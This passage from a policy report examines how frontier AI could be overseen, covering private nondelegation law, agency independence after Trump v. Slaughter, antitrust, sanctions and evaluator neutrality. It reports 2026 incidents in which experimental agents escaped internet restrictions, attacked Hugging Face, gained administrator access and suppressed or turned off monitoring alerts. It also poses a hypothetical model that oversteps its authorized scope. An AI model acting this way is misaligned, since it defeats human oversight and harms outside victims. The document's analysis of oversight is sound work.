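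Rules against moving straight from an overseer to a company are harder to design, because the same few companies employ most of the experts. A long ban could deter good recruits. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes making evaluation a profession, with stable careers, clear conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships for students who agree to serve. This would take years, but it would give evaluators less reason to use the job as a way to get hired by the companies they evaluate. In the meantime, an overseer could at least bar employees from handling work on a company while they are discussing a job with it.

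Compulsory industry funding can work for a public agency as well as for a private body. The oil spill commission recommended that industry fees pay for the new offshore safety agency, as they already did for the NRC.

When leaders overrule their technical staff, they should have to record the reasons and send them to someone outside the organization, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general. This could have revealed that FAA managers were siding with Boeing against their own specialists, though it would not have exposed Boeing's deception. It would work equally well for an industry board that softened its examiners' findings.

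To keep the rules from entrenching incumbents, a public body should decide which companies they cover, and applicants should get an answer by a fixed date. Potential competitors also need a chance to object before a rule takes effect, because they will seldom have seats on an industry board, and an agency that talks mostly to the leading developers could easily overlook them.

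## Legal authority and public acceptance

A competitor that loses out under an industry body's rule can sue, arguing that the body never had the right to bind it. Courts decide such questions of legal authority, but public acceptance depends on whether people believe the body's verdicts. The Commerce Department used a legal power against Fable 5 but published no standard that people who distrusted the administration could use to judge the decision. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack bound nobody, so its influence depended on whether readers believed it.

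### When can a private body use government power?

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can help the federal government make or enforce rules only if a federal agency keeps authority over its work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the idea to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that smaller producers had to accept. In 1940 the Court upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

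The Court applied the same test in 2025 to a nonprofit that calculates figures used to set phone companies' payments into a federal fund. Challengers said the Federal Communications Commission rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. The Court said it was enough that nothing took effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Under this doctrine, the agency must have the final say, but it doesn't have to deliberate carefully before giving its approval.

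The most important recent dispute is about horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could not reject a rule on policy grounds. When people complained about a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the authority's view. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then let the FTC cancel, add to or change the authority's rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's.

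In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit accepted that repair in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* but struck down the authority's enforcement powers, which let it investigate, search, fine and sue without asking the FTC first. The court compared this to a city that lets car enthusiasts with radar guns pull drivers over and ticket them. The enthusiasts would be enforcing the law even if the police reviewed the fines afterwards.

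One of the court's examples was a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The authority's investigators searched the trailer, and he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. An administrative judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review it. In other cases the accused settles, so the FTC may never rule on the penalty.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, upheld the same enforcement powers in 2025, reasoning that the FTC could review penalties and make a rule requiring the authority to get permission before acting. The losing parties in both cases have asked the Supreme Court to review the rulings, and the federal government wants it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. The petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Unless the Court settles the disagreement, an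 AI law on the same pattern could be valid in Ohio and invalid in Texas.

FINRA has mostly won its cases. Its longest dispute is with Alpine Securities, a brokerage that it accused in 2019 of misusing customers' money. FINRA later tried to expel Alpine through a fast procedure, but a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that it could not expel the firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. FINRA changed its rules to comply. The ruling was narrow, but Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) warned that it left room for broader legal challenges to FINRA. In April 2026 a federal judge dismissed Alpine's remaining claims, finding that FINRA is a private body that "is subordinate to the SEC", according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

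A judge dismissed a challenge by brokers to FINRA's enforcement power without deciding whether a firm facing FINRA penalties has a right to a jury. That claim has to go directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). In another 2026 case, the Sixth Circuit ruled against a company owner who said FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered, but it also raised doubts about penalties imposed without a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). By October, a penalized broker was asking the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

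### What an AI body would need

Thomas's industry body would satisfy the courts on rule-writing, because the supervising agency would approve every rule and could substitute its own. Its enforcement powers would be more open to legal challenge. Thomas would let the agency bring its own cases against developers, but the Fifth Circuit also objected that the FTC could not stop the racing authority's investigations or overrule its charging decisions. To be legally safe, Congress would have to let the agency stop or take over any case, and suspend penalties until the agency had reviewed them. If a model was too dangerous for enforcement to wait for that review, the agency could issue the order itself.

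The body's industry governors could also expose it to a legal challenge. The Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that the racing law put people with a financial interest in charge of their competitors. A developer could make that claim more easily against a board that included employees of Google or OpenAI. The body's best defence would be that the agency has the final say, and the board's majority of independent governors would help.

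A pure certifier raises fewer difficulties because it uses less government power. The Commerce Department could set a precise pass mark, have a private laboratory measure the model, and then decide whether to act. The laboratory would then have the kind of advisory role that the Supreme Court has accepted. The difficulties return if the standard is so vague that the certifier has to write the rule itself. They also return if the law bans release without a certificate and no official can overrule a refusal, because a private company could then keep a model off the market.

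The doctrine restricts only federal power, so the certifiers in California and Connecticut would face other legal tests. It would not affect the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI if the Authority remained voluntary.

### What remains of agency independence

Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies from politics by letting the president fire them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic members of the FTC, including Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming they had done anything wrong. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his power to do so, 6–3, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled a 1935 precedent, reasoning that people who use the president's executive power must answer to him.

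An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for companies, judges them in-house or sues them on the government's behalf. An AI regulator would do most of these things, so the president could almost certainly fire its leaders at will. On the same day, the Court let Congress keep protecting the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would also upset agencies such as the SEC (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The SEC is the Treasury's choice to supervise an AI body.

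The decision makes less difference to SAFE, MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act, which would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, because the president could already fire the Commerce Secretary. It does much more damage to proposals for a separate, independent commission. Such a commission could still have expert members from both parties, but they could lose their jobs over a decision the president disliked.

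Congress can also require Senate confirmation, fair procedures, a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority for major decisions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. If the president's party held three of five seats, a rule requiring four votes would force it to win over at least one member of the other party, but the rule could also block an urgent order. A president who wanted no enforcement could exploit a minimum attendance rule by firing several members and leaving their seats empty.

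The ruling may leave room for a public referee, because the Court said that an agency with no executive power need not fall under the same rule. A government laboratory might therefore be able to protect its director from removal if it tested only models that companies had volunteered, published the results and left every decision to others. Its claim would be weaker if it could demand access to models, since courts treat subpoena power as executive. No court has yet ruled on such a laboratory for AI.

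### Would a private board be safer from politics?

Thomas relies on *Slaughter* to claim that an industry body's board, whose members the president cannot fire, is now the strongest protection from political swings. But the nondelegation doctrine requires the board to be subordinate to a supervising agency, which he concedes will always follow the party in power. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, the agency would need to control investigations as well as rules, which would give an administration another way to protect a developer it favoured.

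Too much government control could also make the board part of the government. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government because Congress had created it for public purposes and kept the power to appoint most of its directors. In 2015 the Court reached the same conclusion in a different kind of case, also citing the government's control over Amtrak's mission and budget. Thomas's agency could veto board candidates but not choose them, so a court would probably consider the body private. If the court considered it part of the government, the president might be able to remove the governors after all.

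Some critics think it should not matter whether an enforcement body is labeled private. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the racing authority's directors have enough federal power to count as government officers, whom the president, a department head or a court must appoint. Cato filed a brief supporting this position after the Fifth Circuit had rejected it. If the position prevailed, Thomas's governors could lose the protection he values most, since they too would write binding federal rules.

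The board's main advantage is that the White House could not fire its examiners. A nonprofit evaluator with a legal right of access and a duty to publish would have the same advantage but no power to write rules, and it would be easier to defend in court.

### Antitrust law and shared standards

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. An agreement among developers to use a common test for biological risk would carry fairly little legal risk, because each developer could still decide when to release its models. An agreement to delay releases would be much riskier. So would an agreement with cloud companies to refuse any model that lacked the group's certificate, because it could look like a boycott of smaller rivals.

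Standards bodies can be liable under antitrust law. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers responsible after a committee volunteer, who worked for a maker of boiler safety devices, helped produce a letter suggesting that a rival's device broke the society's code. An AI standards body that let developers' staff judge competing models would take a similar risk. Permanent staff with no ties to a developer should make those judgements, using published tests that every company can take on the same terms.

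White House encouragement does not exempt AI companies from antitrust law. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September a White House official said the leading companies should agree on what they wanted and were free to "throttle their models" if they thought the situation was so dire. One company can throttle its own models without antitrust risk, but several that agree to do it together could face lawsuits from competitors or state attorneys general. The antitrust exemption that Thomas wants from Congress should cover only safety measures that the supervising agency has approved, so that companies could not use it to discuss prices or divide up customers.

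### What the polls can and cannot settle

About three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced AI models, according to a Carnegie survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio. The station did not report the exact question or the sample size.

National figures are similar. After the November elections, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also said that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He gave no dates or question wording for these second-hand figures. The four-in-five figure closely matches a Gallup survey from spring 2025, so it may not measure opinion in 2026. That survey asked about rules for data security as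 well as AI safety.

Even if all these figures are accurate, they do not show that the public prefers a regulator to a referee. Someone who wants the government to require tests might be equally happy with government examiners, licensed certifiers or an industry body. The polls also measure support for rules in general, before any rule has caused people to lose a useful product.

Lawmakers would learn more from an experiment. Researchers could show people the same report on a dangerous model, randomly attributed to a federal agency, an industry body or a nonprofit, and ask whether they believed it and would accept a ban based on it. The most useful result would be the gap between Democrats and Republicans for each institution, and how that gap changed with the president's party.

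### Disputes over evaluators' neutrality

Nonprofit evaluators already face distrust in Washington. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading developers. Critics have also attacked people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long treated advanced AI as a major danger.

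One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, though it used free computing credits from OpenAI in the investigation. Defenders of these groups reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well qualified to test their models.

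An evaluator who is married to a developer's employee, or who used to work for the developer, might be too lenient, while one who believes AI is extremely dangerous might be too strict. Evaluators can deal with the first problem by disclosing close ties and staying out of cases that involve them. The second is harder, because almost anyone who knows enough to test AI models has an opinion about how dangerous they are. These opinions would matter less if evaluators did not choose the pass mark, and if those with different views repeated one another's tests.

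The alternatives also have problems. Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, already tests AI systems for clients and has fewer links to the safety movement, but it would have an incentive to please its customers. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would require fierce competitors to trust one another with their secrets.

Supporters of private evaluators can argue that a government agency would be distrusted just as much, though along party lines. This is plausible after *Slaughter*, because if the president can fire the head of the agency, his opponents may assume that a favourable verdict on a model rewards a friendly company. CAISI's informal reports to the White House give them some reason to worry. But the agency may not be distrusted as much as private evaluators, and it at least has to defend its final decisions in court. It could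 also publish test results from private evaluators with different political and professional backgrounds, so that people would not have to rely only on the administration's word.

### Reasons, hearings and appeals

People are more likely to accept a verdict they dislike if they can see how the body reached it and how to challenge it. The table compares what the law provides in three kinds of institution.

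| | Federal agency | Horse-racing authority | IVO under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Agency usually publishes a draft and takes comments | FTC publishes each proposed rule for comment, then has 60 days to decide | Commerce sets the requirements; the IVO submits a testing plan to get its licence |
| Reasons | Agency must justify its decision if someone challenges it in court | Administrative judges and the FTC give reasons when they decide appeals | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report |
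| Chance to respond | Varies; the FTC holds some hearings in-house | An administrative judge can hear a disputed penalty afresh | Developer has 14 days to plan its response to any weaknesses |
| Appeal | Federal court | FTC | Commerce decides whether to halt a model; courts have limited power until the order is final |

Adding stages to a process does not always make it fairer. Alpine's dispute with FINRA had lasted about seven years when a judge dismissed its claims in 2026, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before a dispute of that length ended. An AI body could instead offer one quick hearing before a judge with a security clearance. The supervising agency should also publish its reasons for approving the body's rules, because under the nondelegation doctrine it could approve them without real scrutiny.

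Most appeals processes protect companies that think a verdict was too strict. If an IVO passes a model too easily, the developer has no reason to complain, and the people the model might hurt usually have no right to appeal. Congress could let a public advocate or a state attorney general request a second assessment, paid for from a common fund. A strict time limit would keep opponents of AI from using such requests to block every release.

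## What happens when a developer fails

A second assessment protects nobody if a developer that fails it can carry on as before. The possible sanctions range from a critical report, which a company can ignore, to a ban on release. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and estimates what each might cost a hypothetical developer that earns $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. Its next model should bring in $1 billion a month more than the current one.

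| Sanction | Does it need state power? | What it might cost |
|---|---|---|
| Critical report | No, although the examiner may need it to get access | Nothing directly, but the report can worry customers and help people who sue |
| Lost certificate | No, unless the law requires a certificate | $190 million a year, if 190 customers paying $1 million each leave |
| Lost legal protection or government contracts | Yes | $800 million a year, if government work is 2% of revenue and all of it ends |
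| Fine | Yes, unless the developer agreed to fines in a contract | $365 million for a year at the $1 million a day that the FRONTIER Act sets for breaches such as missing a report; $1.2 billion at the EU's maximum of 3% |
| Court order | Yes | $1 billion, if it delays the launch by a month |
| Ban on release | Yes | $3 billion for 90 days |

The customer figure is loosely based on Anthropic. When the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, it reported more than 1,900 customers that had each paid at least $1 million over the past year, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. The estimate assumes that one in ten would leave.

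Losing a certificate is a weaker kind of sanction than a fine, but it could hurt this developer far more. FINRA's $4.2 million fine in November would equal about 55 minutes of the developer's revenue.

Fines alone may not be enough to enforce even a ban. The FRONTIER Act sets a higher fine, $10 million a day, for defying an order to halt a model. Over 90 days that comes to $900 million, while obeying the order would cost the developer $3 billion in revenue. A developer that kept more than 30% of that revenue as profit would make more money by releasing the model and paying the fine. The Act's threat of up to ten years in prison for willful disobedience probably matters more, because executives would have to serve the sentence themselves.

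### A failed test two weeks before launch

Suppose that on 15 February 2027 this developer's new model fails a published test of whether it does only what its user has authorized. To pass, the model can overstep in at most 3 of 1,000 tasks, but it oversteps in 6. The developer objects that the instructions in 4 of those 6 tasks were ambiguous, so only 2 should count. The developer plans to launch the model on 1 March.

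The columns below are based on Ball's voluntary certifiers, Thomas's industry body, ARI's regulator and the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Each column describes its system as if it were already running.

| | Licensed certifier | Industry body | Government agency | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the failure | Developer and certifier | Developer and the body's staff; the supervising agency if there is an appeal | Developer and government examiners | Developer and Commerce at the same time; the public gets a summary by 17 March |
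| Who decides | Certifier decides on the certificate, developer on the release | Industry body | Agency | Auditor judges the safeguards; only the Commerce Secretary can halt the model |
| How quickly | Perhaps days | Perhaps days, then eight months or more if an appeal is as slow as the SEC's | No deadline for an ordinary dispute | Developer's plan by 1 March; auditor's opinion of it by 8 March |
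| Who hears the appeal | No fixed body; the developer can try a rival certifier | Supervising agency, then a federal court | Federal court | A federal court if Commerce halts the model, with limited powers at first |
| Internal use in the meantime | Continues | Stops | Probably stops | Continues unless Commerce halts it |

Under the certifier scheme, the developer could launch on time without a certificate. It would give up Ball's safe harbour, but that covers only misuse by other people, so the developer would lose little legal protection against the danger the test had revealed.

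The outside auditor would promptly report the failure to the government, but the developer could still launch on 1 March unless its own safety framework forbade it. The developer's plan for fixing the problem would be due that day, and the auditor would have another week to decide whether the plan was good enough. The Commerce Secretary could intervene only over an imminent catastrophic risk, and overstepping in 6 tasks out of 1,000 probably wouldn't qualify.

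The industry body and the agency would both keep the model off the market during the dispute. That is safer, but expensive for a developer that turns out to be right about the four tasks. An eight-month wait would cost it $8 billion in revenue, more than six times the largest European fine, so a slow appeal can cost a developer more than the sanction it is appealing against.

The outcome in the agency column also depends on the bill. Under MONITOR, the model would stay off the market but the company could keep using it internally, while under SAFE, the developer might be able to launch it during the dispute if the Commerce Secretary did nothing.

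### What companies stopped and what authorities did

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, the Wall Street Journal reported. The company had paused some training in August. After an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models. Anthropic had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities by the end of August.

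*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their companies' voluntary pauses while calling for tighter rules. The pauses show that a developer can stop quickly when it wants to. But each company chose its own test and pass mark, and can decide for itself when to restart. A rival that kept going could win customers during a pause.

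Public authorities took longer. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. On 26 October, Curi (2026) reported the next step in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry also covers METR. This does not mean METR is accused of wrongdoing, but it could make other evaluators more reluctant to investigate incidents.

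Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said records of the incidents showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. Infobae reported that he also helps lead a White House task force that told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. According to MeriTalk, Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they are responsible if their products hack websites. These statements make it harder for a company to blame a "rogue" model, but they create no penalty.

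Congress has mostly gathered information so far. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. Democrats have signalled that, once they take control in January, they will examine how companies disclose incidents. Lau and colleagues report that a new cross-party House caucus also plans to assess the causes of AI failures and inform Congress's response. A committee can embarrass a company and demand documents, but it cannot fine the company or order it to change its tests.

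California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that this was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

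Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack.

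The investigation has already uncovered more than OpenAI voluntarily disclosed. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. But California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, the state's legal right to documents did not get it a full account before it sued.

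Two days after Bonta sued, Arizona's attorney general said her state had begun a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over fears that AI agents had got into banks' systems. 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки* notes that the investigation may not lead to charges.

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 within a day of hearing about a jailbreak, whereas the first state lawsuit over actual break-ins took almost four months. Commerce could use export controls immediately, while Bonta had to gather evidence and ask a court to act.

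The EU's AI Office had apparently not fined or restricted any developer of general-purpose models by early December, only four months after it gained the power to enforce the rules. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's incidents, including whether they had affected European organizations. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information and said officials were assessing the replies.

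The case could test how far the AI Act applies inside a laboratory. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Act exempts some research, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat them as failures to assess the risks of internal research. If that argument fails, the AI Office could have strong powers over released models but be unable to punish the kind of breach that worried people most in 2026.

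### Harm during training and internal use

A certificate issued just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running on experimental models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during experiments and training. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

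Routine internal use also carries risks. In another incident described in the complaint, groups of experimental agents got administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's critical systems. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring.

Existing laws mostly don't cover this stage. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now calls that omission a mistake (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by not publishing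 risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, September 2026).

ARI's blueprint, the SAFE draft and Thomas's plan would all cover internal use, but two other proposals would leave gaps. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt internal use only over an imminent catastrophe, and MONITOR would not require approval until release.

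Before a model is ready for release, an examiner should check the laboratory instead of the model, because the release test would not be enough. Testers have to turn off a model's safeguards to learn how well it can hack, and a model still in training may change the next day. The developer could be required to show that its test environment is isolated, that people are monitoring it, and that they can shut everything down quickly.

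A referee could check part of a developer's containment by putting a harmless program inside the test environment and seeing whether it can contact an outside server. If it can, the developer fails, and there is little to dispute. A pass would prove less, because an agent might still escape through a vulnerability nobody knows about, which is partly how OpenAI's agent got into Hugging Face. Continuous monitoring and immediate incident reports would still be necessary.

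California may eventually try to close the gap itself. On 18 November the state recommended legislation that would set safety and security standards, require continuing oversight of developers and provide for emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The recommendations do not yet bind anyone.

### Does a referee need a regulator behind it?

Supporters of a regulator argue that a referee's verdict is only advice unless the state can enforce it. INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom, for example, carried much more weight once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut the plant. Supporters of a referee reply that customers, insurers and people who sue can punish a developer without a regulator.

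A developer's customers can act fastest. Large American banks have begun to restrict outside AI agents from accessing customer accounts and making transactions, according to a Reuters report cited by 24 Chasa. A bank does not have to prove in court that an agent is dangerous before blocking it. But these restrictions protect the bank's own customers, not strangers whom the agents might attack. A customer that values a model's abilities may also keep using it when most of the risk falls on other people.

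Lawsuits can help people with no ties to the developer, but usually only after somebody has been harmed. Reuters reported that OpenAI faces more than 30 lawsuits over a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A referee's warning could be valuable evidence in such a case if it showed that a developer knew of a danger and did nothing, but it would not stop a launch two weeks away.

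Insurers could act before any harm occurred by refusing to cover a model that had failed a test. A developer with $40 billion a year might simply go without insurance, unless the law required it. Even then, the insurer would care mainly about losses up to the policy's limit.

These private pressures also depend on the state. People who sue need courts, and customers can react only to failures they know about. When Anthropic filed to go public, it warned investors that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, Infobae reported. Investors had a reason to worry about safety partly because of a public agency's inquiry.

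The private alternatives are therefore most convincing for ordinary failures that hurt a developer's own customers. They are weak when a failure is secret, the victims are strangers or the harm would be irreversible. In those cases a referee needs the backing of someone who can stop a model. That could be an official or judge with a narrow duty to enforce verdicts, and need not be an agency that writes all the rules. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has proposed combining the power to stop a model with mandatory incident reports and liability, according to Lau and colleagues.

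In the invented case, a failed test could trigger an automatic 14-day hold. Two outside teams would separately read the records of the four disputed tasks. Meanwhile, the developer could keep testing the model on isolated machines but could not use it for ordinary work. A named official would then have to clear or block the model in writing. The hold would end on 1 March, the planned launch date, so the developer would lose no sales if the official cleared the model.
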